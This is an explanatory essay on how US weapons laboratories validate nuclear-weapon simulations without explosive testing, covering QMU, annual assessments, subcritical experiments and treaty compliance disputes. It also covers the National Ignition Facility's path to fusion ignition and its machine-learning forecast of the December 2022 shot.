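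Miller says that the laboratories have largely stopped tuning their simulations separately for each test. He says they now check the same simulation against all the tests in a broad category of warhead designs, often without significantly recalibrating it. They have also replaced some adjustable numbers with models based on experimental data, and can explain many results that used to look anomalous. But he admits that matching the whole archive of tests with a single approach is still "beyond the state of the art."

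If this is right, it is the most important improvement in the chain of checks, for the same reason that one setting for all three speeds was better than a separate setting for each. Outsiders can't easily tell how complete the improvement is. Miller gives no figures for how closely the simulations match, and his words "often" and "significant" allow for exceptions. He also writes in the same paper that the programme is "rapidly moving" towards matching broad categories, which suggests that it has not finished. The committee gave some independent support in 2009, when it reported that Livermore was trying to build a model that would explain the tests of many different designs, while Los Alamos was concentrating on how changes in the inputs affected one weapon at a time.

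### The energy balance problem

The best-known success of this effort concerns a discrepancy that had gone unresolved for decades. Livermore developed its first two-dimensional simulations of nuclear explosions in the 1960s. When designers applied them to real tests, the results appeared to violate conservation of energy, the law that energy cannot be created or destroyed. The law was not in doubt, so the error had to be in the simulations or in how people understood the tests.

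Explaining the discrepancy became urgent after 1992, when designers could no longer check their adjustments against new tests.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Omar Hurricane wins E.O. Lawrence Award* (2009) reports that the physicist's team resolved an old anomaly after about a decade of work. The team identified the physical processes responsible, wrote programs to make predictions about them, and then ran experiments to check the predictions. Miller, then the laboratory's director, had worked on the problem nearly thirty years earlier and said that the search for a physics-based explanation had failed for years.

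The description of the anomaly fits the energy balance problem, which Miller's recent paper lists as solved, although neither this account nor the citation in the Department of Energy's *Omar Hurricane, 2009* names the anomaly. The solution is secret, so outsiders have only the laboratories' word that it is right. The published outline still shows that hundreds of nuclear tests had indicated that something was missing but not what it was, and that designers had used adjustable numbers to keep working without finding out.

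### Estimating the error that remains

The laboratories estimate how far off a prediction might be by running a program many times with slightly different inputs, such as the properties of a material, and looking at the spread of the results. The committee found several weaknesses in how the laboratories used this method in 2009. They lacked the computing power to apply it in full detail. The spread depended on which inputs they chose to vary, and would almost certainly have grown if they had varied more.

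The method also assumes that a flawed program can accurately calculate the effect of a change, which the braking program could not do. When the brakes became half as effective, it predicted that the stopping distance would double from 40 metres to 80, but the true distance rose by only half. It predicted no change when the driver reacted more slowly. The committee pointed out a related circularity: the laboratories used their programs to identify which parts of those same programs most needed improvement.

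A single percentage can also describe two different situations. To adapt the committee's example, suppose a factory's fire extinguishers have a 90% chance of working. This may mean that manufacturing is sloppy and one extinguisher in ten is a dud. A building owner who installs two then has a 99% chance that at least one works. Or it may mean that the extinguishers are all identical and nobody is sure that the chemical inside puts out this kind of fire. There is then a 10% chance that every one of them will fail, and buying more does not help. Better manufacturing would fix the first problem, while the second requires research. The committee wanted the laboratories to report these two kinds of uncertainty separately.

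### Margin divided by uncertainty

Since 2001 the laboratories have organised their estimates with a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). It was developed partly in response to criticism. According to *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a review by the JASON advisers (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), many people had seen the laboratories' research after 1992 as "a giant sandbox" with little connection to the weapons' actual problems. QMU was meant to tie the research to those problems. Experts draw up a watch list of the factors most critical to a weapon's performance. For each factor they estimate the margin M, the distance between expected performance and the point of failure, and the uncertainty U in that distance. They then divide M by U.

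Eardley and colleagues explain the idea with a car engine. A spark well above the minimum strength ignites the fuel, and making it stronger changes almost nothing. Below that minimum, the fuel does not burn and the engine produces no power. They call this sudden drop a cliff. For a system with cliffs, small errors in the calculated power matter much less than how close the system is to a cliff.

For example, a climbing rope might need to hold 8 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a small car. A simulation predicts that it will hold 10, give or take 1. The margin (M) is 10 − 8 = 2 kilonewtons and the uncertainty (U) is 1, so M/U is 2.

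Some years later, the simulation predicts that the aged rope will hold 9.2, give or take 1.5. The uncertainty comes from not knowing exactly how the fibres have changed. The margin is now 1.2, so M/U is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. The best estimate is still that the rope will hold, but a ratio below 1 means that failure is within the range of error, since the rope might hold only 7.7.

The owner could increase the margin by buying a stronger rope or reducing the load. Or the owner could cut samples from the old rope and pull them apart. If these tests confirmed 9.2 but narrowed the uncertainty to 0.5, the ratio would rise to 2.4, although the rope had not changed. QMU appeals to managers because it shows them whether a problem calls for a new part or for more research.

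The load can be uncertain too. If the rope might have to hold 8.5 instead of 8, the uncertainty for the new rope becomes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and its ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3.

The laboratories did not agree on what a figure like "give or take 1" means. In the 2007 assessment, Livermore and Sandia used one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, while Los Alamos used two. Suppose the possible errors in the new rope's strength follow a bell curve. With the same M/U of 2, the chance that the rope holds less than 8 kilonewtons is about 2.3% if 1 kilonewton is one standard deviation, and about 1 in 30,000 if it is two.

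Margin had no single definition. Eardley and colleagues subtracted the uncertainty before calculating the margin, which gives the new rope a margin of 1 and a ratio of 1, but they noted that others might not. They also warned that large errors can be more common than a bell curve would imply, for instance because something is broken. The ratio then has to be much higher to give the same confidence.

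### What the reviewers thought of it

After detailed briefings on several weapons, Eardley and colleagues called QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. For most of the possible failures the laboratories had studied, M/U was between 2 and 10. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, and the laboratory responded with a design change that would raise it a great deal while slightly lowering the ratio for another part. Four years later, the National Academies committee judged QMU "sound and valuable". According to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, Los Alamos credited QMU with two changes that would increase the margin in one warhead, and with settling an investigation into a possible defect after nine years.

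Both reviews criticised the lack of agreement on what QMU was. Some of the scientists who spoke to JASON thought it was mainly statistics, while others thought there were too few tests for that. Eardley and colleagues agreed with the second group and added that the test archive would remain too small for statistics even if testing resumed. GAO found in 2006 that Los Alamos and Livermore were calculating and combining uncertainties differently. It also criticised the NNSA for having no consistent milestones for the work and not formally requiring annual technical reviews of it.

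The National Academies committee wanted the laboratories to use different methods, because it thought competing methods could improve one another if somebody compared them. It had not seen any organised attempt to do so. It did want the laboratories to standardise their vocabulary, starting with the meaning of U, and each to write down what it did, since none had finished its guidance documents. These problems may have eased since 2009, but *Quantification of margins and uncertainty for risk-informed decision analysis* (Alvin, 2010) still described a framework whose use varied between laboratories.

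A more basic objection is that the laboratories can calculate M/U only for failures that somebody has thought of. In 2009 the committee considered the list of critical factors incomplete and warned that people who apply QMU blindly could hide one failure while trying to prevent another. For example, the owner of the rope might buy a thicker one with an excellent ratio for strength, then discover on the cliff that it jams in the pulley.

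Eardley and colleagues acknowledged that QMU could not rule out an overlooked failure, but they were impatient with the objection. They thought people could use "unknown unknowns" to reject anything short of new nuclear tests, and that designers already understood almost everything about the weapons, at least in outline. They were more worried that this knowledge would disappear as older designers retired.

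Eardley and colleagues also suggested measuring how often the experts are wrong by counting the old tests that surprised them. From informal conversations at the laboratories, they guessed that about 24 of nearly 1,200 tests had done so, or 2%. For comparison, they noted that NASA had once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at 1 in 100,000, when the true rate was between 1% and 2%. A surprise rate of 2% would be impressively low for a programme that spent much of its time trying new designs. But nobody had checked the number against the records, and they recommended that an independent historian do so and publish the result.

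They thought that 2% probably overstated the risk for current weapons, which designers had tested and analysed more carefully than earlier ones. But the figure could also be too low, because the designers who made those predictions had fresh test results to correct them, which their successors lack.

### The annual assessment

Each laboratory's design team begins the yearly assessment with a detailed analysis of its weapons. Reviewers inside the laboratory check the analysis, and then a "red team" looks for faults in it. The red team includes members from the other laboratories and from outside. The directors send their conclusions to the secretary of energy. A separate panel advises the head of US Strategic Command, the military headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, who reports to the secretary of defense. The two secretaries then write to the president about the weapons' safety and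 reliability and say whether a nuclear test is necessary.

The laboratories were slow to bring QMU into this process. In the summer of 2007, a Sandia representative told the committee that the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized." In the 2007 assessment, the laboratories explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed was most important, and they had not yet applied it to safety or security.

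Miller took part in the assessments as Livermore's director and describes the reviews as extremely intense. He says that each director also receives an assessment from a team at the rival laboratory that has done its own work on the data and calculations. In 2009 the committee had strongly favoured a similar arrangement, because the other laboratory would bring different programs and a different philosophy to the same warhead.

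The reviewers are less independent of the weapons laboratories than this list of teams suggests. The National Academies committee concluded that outsiders could examine the laboratories' approach but could not analyze the results themselves, because nearly everyone with the necessary expertise belonged to the nuclear weapons community. Strategic Command's panel included retired weapons designers. Miller himself thinks that Congress or the government should require an extensive external review with access to the secret data, and he says the last one took place in 1999.

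The Department of Energy (2015) counted 19 annual assessments in the programme's first two decades, and Miller writes that they continue to find no technical need for a nuclear test. Critics regard the assessments as a political exercise. The same answer every year could mean that the weapons are sound or that the reviewers are unwilling to give any other. The secret details would help to show which is true. Public evidence shows that the laboratories do report problems with individual parts, as they did with the component whose ratio was too low, and change the parts in response. But outsiders cannot tell how serious a problem would have to be before a director asked for a test.

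Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories because the assessments rest on expert judgement. In 2004, some senior designers told JASON that their younger colleagues were turning from the old test data to simulations. The National Academies committee met young scientists who were enthusiastic about the archive, but it worried that they were not writing up what they learned for other experts to criticise. Studying old tests also can't give them experience in predicting unknown results. They now have to get that experience from non-nuclear and subcritical experiments. Reis and colleagues describe these as stringent tests of both the designers' ability to predict and their programs.

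## Which physical experiments could not be given up?

In 1992 the United States gave up nuclear explosions but no other kind of experiment, and it has since spent heavily on the others. Reis and colleagues write that the planners of stewardship never expected a "peace dividend" from the end of testing. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an internal NNSA plan from 2024 lists 46 investments in scientific and engineering facilities through 2045, and the agency rates 33 of them as highly important. Seven have detailed cost estimates, totaling between $6.7 billion and $9.6 billion. Six of those seven are for experiments, and the other is for making electronics.

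Existing facilities also wear out. Livermore's giant laser is nearly 20 years old, and Sandia's Z machine is nearly 30. GAO reports that refurbishing them, partly to reduce the risk of a catastrophic failure, will cost about $420 million through roughly 2031. Sandia also uses a research reactor to test whether components can survive radiation. Its replacement, due in 2038, may cost up to $3.9 billion.

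Nobody has a reliable estimate of the staff and supplies these facilities will need. The contractors who run the laboratories and other sites estimated that additional staff would cost $1.2 billion a year for twenty years. NNSA officials distrusted the figure and left it out of the plan. The laboratories had interpreted the request differently, so their answers may not have been comparable.

Most of the recent growth in the weapons budget comes from a shift toward producing weapons. The NNSA's administrator asked Congress for $27.4 billion for weapons activities, up from the $19.9 billion requested for 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, 2025). He said the agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on production (Williams, 2026). But production also creates work for experimenters. In *Answers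 from underground*, a Los Alamos magazine article (Gibson, 2025), the laboratory's manager for Nevada experiments says that new designs and new manufacturing processes will both need checking. The proposed budget for 2027 has no line for nuclear explosive tests (Exchange Monitor, 2026).

### What each kind of experiment can show

The laboratories rely on five main kinds of physical evidence.

| Work | What it can show | What it leaves out |
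| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection of weapons taken from the stockpile | Whether parts have cracked, corroded or otherwise changed | How the change affects a nuclear explosion |
| Flight tests with inert payloads | Whether the non-nuclear parts work in flight | The nuclear explosion |
| X-ray imaging of non-nuclear trials | How substitute materials move when explosives compress them | Plutonium and the chain reaction |
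| Materials experiments | How a sample behaves under known conditions | The rest of the weapon |
| Subcritical experiments | How plutonium itself behaves when explosives compress it | The chain reaction and everything after it |

Inspection is the hardest of these to replace with a computer, because someone has to find a crack before a simulation can calculate what it would do. Flight tests reveal different mistakes, because a real flight shakes, heats and cools all the parts together. The 2027 budget proposal would pay for more of the non-nuclear assemblies that these flights carry.

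The laboratories still run whole-system tests where these are legal and affordable. Sandia is developing a new truck for transporting nuclear weapons. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how Sandia's engineers used rockets to drive a full-size truck, loaded with mock weapons, into a barrier. This was the second and last full-scale crash test. The engineers can't afford to stage every possible accident, so they will use the data to build a simulation that can analyse many other kinds of crash. Weapons designers would like to do the same for the nuclear part of a weapon, but their nuclear tests all took place before 1993 and involved older designs.

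Scientists can repeat some smaller experiments hundreds of times, but subcritical experiments are much rarer. In March 2026, staff in Nevada ran the 400th experiment on a launcher they use for training and practice (Nevada National Security Sites, 2026).

### Subcritical experiments

A subcritical experiment uses nuclear material, usually plutonium, but never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States conducts these experiments about 1,000 feet underground in Nevada, in tunnels originally dug for nuclear tests. Ron Cosimi, a Los Alamos engineer who had directed such tests, told Gibson that he suggested reusing the site after the moratorium began. "We had to prove we could do something, and we could learn something," he said. He admitted that the early data were less sophisticated than today's.

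The first subcritical experiment took place in July 1997 and the 27th in December 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* reports the 34th in May 2024. The experiments were therefore about seven months apart on average through 2012 and about twenty months apart after that, compared with roughly a week between nuclear tests at the height of the Cold War.

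As of November 2025, the latest publicly known experiment was the one in May 2024, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Officials had planned another for April 2025, but the NNSA did not answer the newsletter's question about whether it had happened.

Each experiment takes a long time to prepare. The one in May 2024 took place at least seven months later than planned, according to Exchange Monitor's *Livermore fires underground subcritical experiment at Nevada site*. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the engineer in charge of a series due to begin there in early 2026 had been preparing for it since 2018. Miller's group needed only about four months to replace the failed B77. A designer who now waits eight years for a result will be able to compare a prediction with reality only a few times in a career.

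The NNSA wants to run these experiments more often. Los Alamos has scheduled some into 2032. The underground laboratory has one working test area, and two more are under construction. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), a government watchdog, describes plans for another hoist to support the faster pace.

Officials decided in 2014 that they needed better measurements of plutonium. The main new machine, an X-ray accelerator called Scorpius, is now due in 2033. The figures below, from GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), show how the estimates had changed by June 2025.

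| Project | Original cost | Latest cost | Original completion date | Latest completion date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scorpius accelerator | $1.8 billion | $2.2 billion | May 2030 | January 2033 |
| Its tunnels, power supply and control rooms | $560 million | $830 million | December 2026 | November 2029 |

A smaller machine called Zeus, due in 2030, and some other work on the site bring the total to about $3.3 billion.

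Most of the causes GAO lists have little to do with physics. Equipment prices rose. The NNSA asked for $125 million less for the accelerator in 2025 because it had more urgent needs elsewhere, and then resignations at the Energy Department held up a review of the new schedule. The contractor responsible for the tunnels had little experience with large construction projects and overestimated how fast its workers would be. Officials also spent two years disagreeing about a fire extinguishing system. They stopped design work for four months to review it, approved it in August 2023 and abandoned it in April 2025.

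Another difficulty, closer to the laboratories' scientific problem, was how to prove the accelerator's technologies before building it. The Energy Department normally requires the builders of an expensive machine to demonstrate its new technologies at an advanced stage before approving the budget. The NNSA exempted the accelerator from this rule in 2020, because nobody could meet it without building essentially the whole machine. It accepted a lower standard of proof, and independent experts agreed in 2022 that the technologies met it. But the first budget omitted some of the work of joining the parts and testing them. Staff are now assembling a shorter version above ground to find problems before they take the parts down the shaft.

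### What the experiments cannot confirm

A subcritical experiment helps answer the narrow question of whether the program correctly calculates how plutonium behaves when explosives compress it. Chris Frankle, a Los Alamos physicist, told Gibson that without full-scale tests these experiments are "our only source of ground truth" on the subject. His colleague Joseph Martz, who started at the laboratory in the 1980s, calls nuclear testing "the world's biggest shortcut." Designers could explode a weapon to see if it worked, so they did not have to understand every detail.

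The NNSA said the May 2024 experiment "performed as predicted." If the prediction came from a simulation, the result is better evidence for the program's accuracy than a match with old test data, because nobody could have tuned the program to fit a result that didn't exist yet. But the details are secret, so outsiders can't tell how precise the prediction was or whether a worse program would also have passed.

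Even a long series of correct predictions about plutonium would not show that the whole weapon works. Suppose a theatre holds 900 people and has three exits. The staff test each door separately with a crowd and find that it lets 60 people through per minute. A simulation using these figures predicts that if a third of the audience uses each door, the theatre will be empty in five minutes. But two of the doors open onto the same corridor, which has room for only 80 people per minute, so the 600 people who use those doors will need seven and a half minutes to get out.

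The staff measured every door accurately, so repeating the measurements would not reveal the problem. They would find it the first time they opened both doors together. A fire drill for the whole theatre would make them do this even if nobody had thought about the corridor.

The laboratories can't run a full nuclear test. A subcritical experiment has to stop short of the chain reaction, so it gives no direct evidence about the later stages of an explosion. To study those, scientists use archived test data and laboratory experiments, such as those on laser fusion, that reproduce some of the extreme conditions. Only the simulation connects all the stages, so new experiments can reveal errors in parts of it but can't confirm that the whole simulation is right.

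A test of one part can sometimes reveal the cause of an error that a whole-system test would only detect, as the footbridge example showed. Modern instruments also record more than those of the 1990s. For a weapon that has changed little since its original tests, the most urgent question is often whether one known change matters, and an experiment on the affected part may answer it. Testing individual parts becomes a weaker substitute for testing the whole system as more parts change at once, because the changes may affect one another.

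The experiments also depend on analysis for their safety. Before each one, staff must evaluate whether it will stay subcritical under normal and abnormal conditions, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *NNSS Report for February 2026* (2026). Other governments do not have access to these evaluations, which is one reason for the dispute over what happens at the old test sites.

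### The dispute over "zero yield"

The test ban treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and sets no minimum size. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, its director, Daryl Kimball, explains that the main negotiating countries understand this to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but to permit subcritical experiments. Russia has publicly accepted that size makes no difference, and in 2017 its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, co-wrote an article saying that the ban applies "whatever the yield." The present dispute is mostly about whether countries obey the rule.

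Compliance is hard to check because observers abroad may be unable to tell a permitted experiment from a very small nuclear explosion. The United States, Russia and China all still work at their former test sites. The treaty's monitoring network is good at detecting larger explosions but can miss very small ones, and inspections can't begin yet.

In May 2019 Robert Ashley, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard. When a reporter asked whether Russia was actually conducting tests that violated it, he replied that the Russians had "the capability to do it." Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called the accusation "a crude provocation." Kimball points out that Ashley gave no dates, and that annual US reports on treaty compliance stopped elaborating on the charge after 2021. Kimball campaigns for the treaty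 and so has a reason to play down violations, but Ashley's answer supports his doubts. Having the equipment for a forbidden test is not evidence of having done one, and the United States has a suitable site too.

The United States made a more specific accusation against China in February 2026, saying that it had conducted a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. NNSA (2026) describes the test as "decoupled", meaning it was arranged to muffle the signal that reaches distant seismometers. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to create an excuse for American testing (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*).

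The theory that China muffled the explosion makes the inconclusive seismic data even harder to interpret. A well-muffled explosion would leave only a faint signal, which can also have other causes. The US government may have better evidence that it keeps secret, but outsiders can't settle the question without it.

Judging such a signal also requires a model of what a muffled explosion looks like from far away, and scientists have to check that model against real measurements. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to collect data for checking and improving the models the United States uses to detect other countries' nuclear tests.

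President Trump had accused Russia and China of testing before the February 2026 statement. Soon after his October 2025 order to test "on an equal basis," he told a television interviewer that both countries were testing "but they don't talk about it." His energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the planned American tests as "non-critical," which Kimball takes to mean subcritical experiments like those already under way. If so, the order changed little. But "equal" could also mean very small nuclear explosions, if the president believes Russia and China are conducting them. Kimball says these would require costly changes to the underground laboratory in Nevada and have little military value for a country with long testing experience.

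Letting foreigners watch could reduce suspicion. In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, publicly proposed measures to build confidence among the nuclear powers, and the American laboratories have studied how to carry them out. Countries would agree on standard instruments that show whether an experiment produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 2023 the NNSA also let experts from outside the government visit its underground laboratory. Kimball wants the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to begin technical talks without waiting for the test ban to take effect.

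The proposal would let a country keep the purpose and results of an experiment secret while showing that it stayed subcritical. But governments would still have to allow foreign-approved instruments near some of their most secret work. The instruments would also cover only the experiments that a country declared, so they could show that a known experiment stayed subcritical but could not rule out a hidden test elsewhere.

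## Did the simulations predict fusion ignition correctly?

The National Ignition Facility, the giant laser at Livermore, gives outsiders their best chance to check the weapons laboratories' predictions. Its scientists use programs closely related to the weapons programs, and they have published many of their forecasts and results. No laboratory had achieved fusion ignition before, so they could not adjust their programs to match an earlier success.

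The laser fires 192 beams at a tiny target containing two heavy forms of hydrogen. This squeezes and heats the hydrogen until some of its atoms fuse and release energy. Ignition occurs when the fuel heats itself and releases more energy than the laser delivered to the target. Gain is the energy released divided by the energy delivered, so ignition requires a gain above 1. This calculation leaves out the electricity needed to run the laser, which is much greater than the energy that reaches the target.

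### What the experts expected

Fusion researchers had been too optimistic before. *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy* (Mehlhorn, 2024) reports that Livermore had a secret laser fusion programme by 1963 and that its leaders predicted they would break even by 1973. In 1974 the private company KMS Fusion announced that it had produced fusion with a laser and promised electricity for the grid within ten years. It attracted investors, but its results fell far short of what the simulations had predicted.

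When Livermore planned its giant laser in the 1990s, the best simulations indicated that ignition was feasible in a laboratory, as Reis and colleagues recount. The Energy Department asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. A 16-person committee under the Caltech physicist Steven Koonin spent about a year on it, according to Fusion Program Notes' *ICF Academy Panel Report* (1997). Miller quotes the committee's conclusion that "the achievement of ignition appears likely," but adds that its members privately put the chance at 50/50.

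Few readers would take "likely" to mean an even chance. But the private odds are second-hand. Miller got them in a private communication from John Lindl, a Livermore fusion scientist, and Miller published them 28 years after the review, when ignition had already happened. Miller also once ran the programme that built the laser, and low odds make the achievement more impressive.

The committee did publish some reasons for caution. The case for the new laser rested partly on extrapolating from results at an older, smaller one, where scientists had to meet a list of technical milestones. According to the National Academies' *Executive Summary*, after Livermore changed the planned target, experiments no longer met several of these milestones and barely met others, though scientists thought they understood why.

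Hitz reported in *Study Cautiously Optimistic on Inertial Confinement Fusion* that a later review by the JASON advisers had concluded that the critical technologies for ignition experiments would probably be in place by 2010. This forecast about equipment held up well. After the first ignition campaign failed, a 2012 Department of Energy review found no systematic fault in the laser or the way Livermore ran it, but the targets had not behaved as the simulations predicted.

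### The first campaign fell far short

The first campaign ran from 2009 to 2012. Its best shot released 2.5 kilojoules of fusion energy, according to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. By 2012 the laser could deliver 1,850 kilojoules, so ignition at full power would have required more than 700 times as much fusion energy.

The NNSA had based the campaign's schedule on the simulations. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* quotes Chris Deeney, an NNSA official, telling reporters, "Clearly the codes are not exactly replicating the reality of the implosion experiments." He said that if the codes had been accurate, he would have been announcing ignition.

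In a February 2013 Livermore presentation, Callahan (2013) put the remaining gap at a factor of two to three in pressure, or five to ten in energy released. Once the fuel begins to heat itself strongly, the energy released rises very steeply, so a shot can come fairly close to ignition and still release almost nothing. Callahan was presumably measuring the distance to the start of that steep rise, which would explain why these factors are so much smaller than the shortfall of more than 700 times. The steepness also makes ignition hard to forecast, because a modest error in the calculated pressure can change the result from a few kilojoules to a few thousand.

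One shot from March 2012 shows how far apart simulation and measurement could be. Clark and colleagues published an analysis of it in 2016, and *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) partly reproduces that analysis. The results are neutron counts, which convert roughly into kilojoules because each fusion reaction releases one neutron and a fixed amount of energy.

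| What the simulation included | Energy released (kilojoules) | Ratio to the measured energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A perfect target, squeezed perfectly evenly | 93 | 79 |
| Only the uneven squeeze | 11 | 9 |
| Only the disturbance from the film supporting the capsule | 6.2 | 5 |
| All the imperfections, in two dimensions | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| The imperfections in three dimensions | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Actual measurement | 1.2 | 1 |

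### Why the simulations were too optimistic

Small imperfections mattered much more than the scientists had expected. In the simulation of the March 2012 shot, the film, a plastic membrane hundreds of times thinner than a human hair, cut the energy by a factor of 15 on its own. The uneven squeeze, which makes the capsule bulge where the pressure is lower, cut it by a factor of about 8, and roughness on the capsule's surface cut it by a factor of 5.

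If these three effects had multiplied, they would have cut the energy by a factor of 600. In the two-dimensional simulation, all the imperfections together cut it by a factor of 30. Letting them vary in all three dimensions raised the factor to more than 50. So scientists couldn't work out the combined effect by studying each flaw separately, and they needed a large computer to simulate them all at once.

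Imperfections were only part of the explanation. Even the perfect target in the table releases only 93 kilojoules, far less than the laser's energy. That simulation was run after the shot, so it presumably already allowed for a weaker squeeze than the planners had hoped for. The Department of Energy's reviewers found that less laser energy reached the capsule than expected, and that the capsule collapsed more slowly than ignition required in the simulations. Shell material was also mixing into the fuel.

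*New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) reports that by February 2015, simulations that included the newly identified problems disagreed much less with the measurements. But these simulations explained shots that had already happened, which calibration can also do. Adding flaws to a simulation is better than adjusting an arbitrary parameter because scientists can look for the flaws in other evidence. For example, X-ray images show defects exactly where the film touches the capsule.

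### From 2.5 kilojoules to ignition

Over the following years, Livermore's scientists made the squeeze more even and more stable, made higher-quality targets and got more of the laser's energy into the fuel. The table gives the best results, taken from Livermore's slides and annual reports.

| When | Best energy released (kilojoules) | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 to 2012 | 2.5 | about 0.001 |
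| Mid-2010s | 25 | |
| Late 2010s | 55 | |
| November 2020 | 100 | |
| February 2021 | 170 | |
| August 2021 | 1,350 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 3,150 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 5,200 | |
| April 2025 | 8,600 | 4.1 |

Official expectations fell while the results were improving. According to the American Institute of Physics, the NNSA reported in May 2016 that the question was whether the laser could reach ignition in its existing configuration, not when. It is hard to say whether this was too pessimistic, because the laser did reach ignition six years later, but only after Livermore had raised its energy by about 8%, from 1.9 to 2.05 megajoules.

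The 2021 results show the cliff. The highest energy yield rose eightfold between February and 8 August, when a shot released about 70% of the energy needed for ignition (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2022). Scientists repeated the experiment with the same design that October and November, but the results were uneven. Targets and laser pulses vary slightly from shot to shot, and Kustowski and colleagues write that the repeats showed the design's "extreme sensitivity."

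The repeats showed how much luck was involved. In September 2022 the team began using the more powerful laser and a design that tolerated defects better. The first shot released more than a megajoule. On 5 December, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15. This was the first ignition in a laboratory, about ten years after the first campaign ended without achieving it.

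Results still vary a great deal. An improved design released 5 megajoules in February 2025 and 8.6 megajoules, from 2.08 delivered, when the team tried it again on 7 April. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and better laser performance. By October 2025 the facility had reached ignition ten times, according to the news site OKDIARIO.

By early December 2026, Livermore had announced no result higher than 8.6 megajoules, partly because of problems with the laser. Debris had damaged its optics, and Livermore temporarily limited its energy to 1.9 megajoules, according to Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*. Gordon Brunton, the facility's director, blamed the damage on delays in maintenance funding and expected to restore the laser to 2.05 megajoules in the second half of 2026.

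### Correcting a simulation with four shots

Like the weapons designers, Livermore's fusion scientists had many simulations and few real measurements, so they trained a machine-learning model on simulations first and then corrected it with experiments. Brian Spears described this approach in *Deep learning for physics* in 2018 and later helped lead the modelling for the ignition shot.

As a simplified example, suppose somebody wants to throw a ball over a ditch 10 metres wide. A simulation predicts that a perfect throw from the old catapult will go 10 metres, but four real throws fall short because the arm wobbles and the ball sometimes slips. A new catapult, which nobody has used yet, has a stronger spring, and the simulation predicts that a perfect throw from it will go 14 metres.

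| Throw | Old catapult, measured (metres) | Distance lost | New catapult with the same loss (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 12.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 40% | 8.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 20% | 11.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 50% | 7.0 |

The simulation alone predicts that the new catapult will clear the ditch easily. Combining it with the old catapult's throws, which aren't enough for a forecast on their own, suggests that about half of the new catapult's throws will get across. This assumes that the new catapult goes wrong in the same ways as the old one. If the stronger spring makes the arm wobble more, the forecast is too high.

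The fusion team did something similar with the August 2021 shot and three of its repeats. First, they ran about 30,000 simulations of capsules with different combinations of imperfections. They used the results to train a surrogate model, a fast neural network that approximates the slow simulation, because the next step required about a million calculations.

For each of the four real shots, the team then searched for combinations of imperfections that would make the surrogate reproduce the measurements, including the number of neutrons, the temperature, and the size and shape of the hot fuel. Usually many combinations fit, so the team kept a range of them and recorded how probable each was. They then combined the results from the four shots to estimate how the imperfections varied from one shot to the next. In Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, Kelli Humbird,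 one of the team's leaders, called this "a distribution of things that go wrong."

Finally, they applied the same imperfections to the new design. They might have only two weeks before a shot, which was too little time for another 30,000 simulations. So they ran a few dozen, chosen to be as informative as possible, and used them to adapt the existing surrogate, a technique called transfer learning. The surrogate then calculated how much energy the new design would release with each likely combination of imperfections. The probability of ignition was the fraction of these results that exceeded the laser's energy.

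Unlike the catapult table, the method can account for the same flaw damaging some designs more than others. According to Spears, the model showed that the new design would be little affected by many problems that had hurt earlier ones. A simple average of past results could not have shown this. But the team still had to assume that four shots had revealed most of what could go wrong, and that the simulation could correctly calculate the effects in the new design.

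There were few real shots, but the analysis still took more than 30 million processor-hours, according to Gizmodo. A single processor would need about 3,400 years to do it.

### The odds before the shot

The team finished its forecast in late November 2022 and showed it to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. The team put the chance of ignition at just over 50%, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. The team also predicted that the shot would probably release two to three times as much energy as the August 2021 record. The shot released 2.3 times as much.

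FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reported the forecast that same December. Imperial College London's talk abstract *Predicting fusion ignition* also dates the forecast to a week before the shot and gives ignition a probability of around 50%.

Other published figures differ. Livermore's account gives 50.2% for the December design and 17.3% for the August 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues, who include members of the same team, gave 48% and 7% in November 2023. The December figures are nearly the same, but the August figures differ by a factor of about two and a half, which the accounts don't explain.

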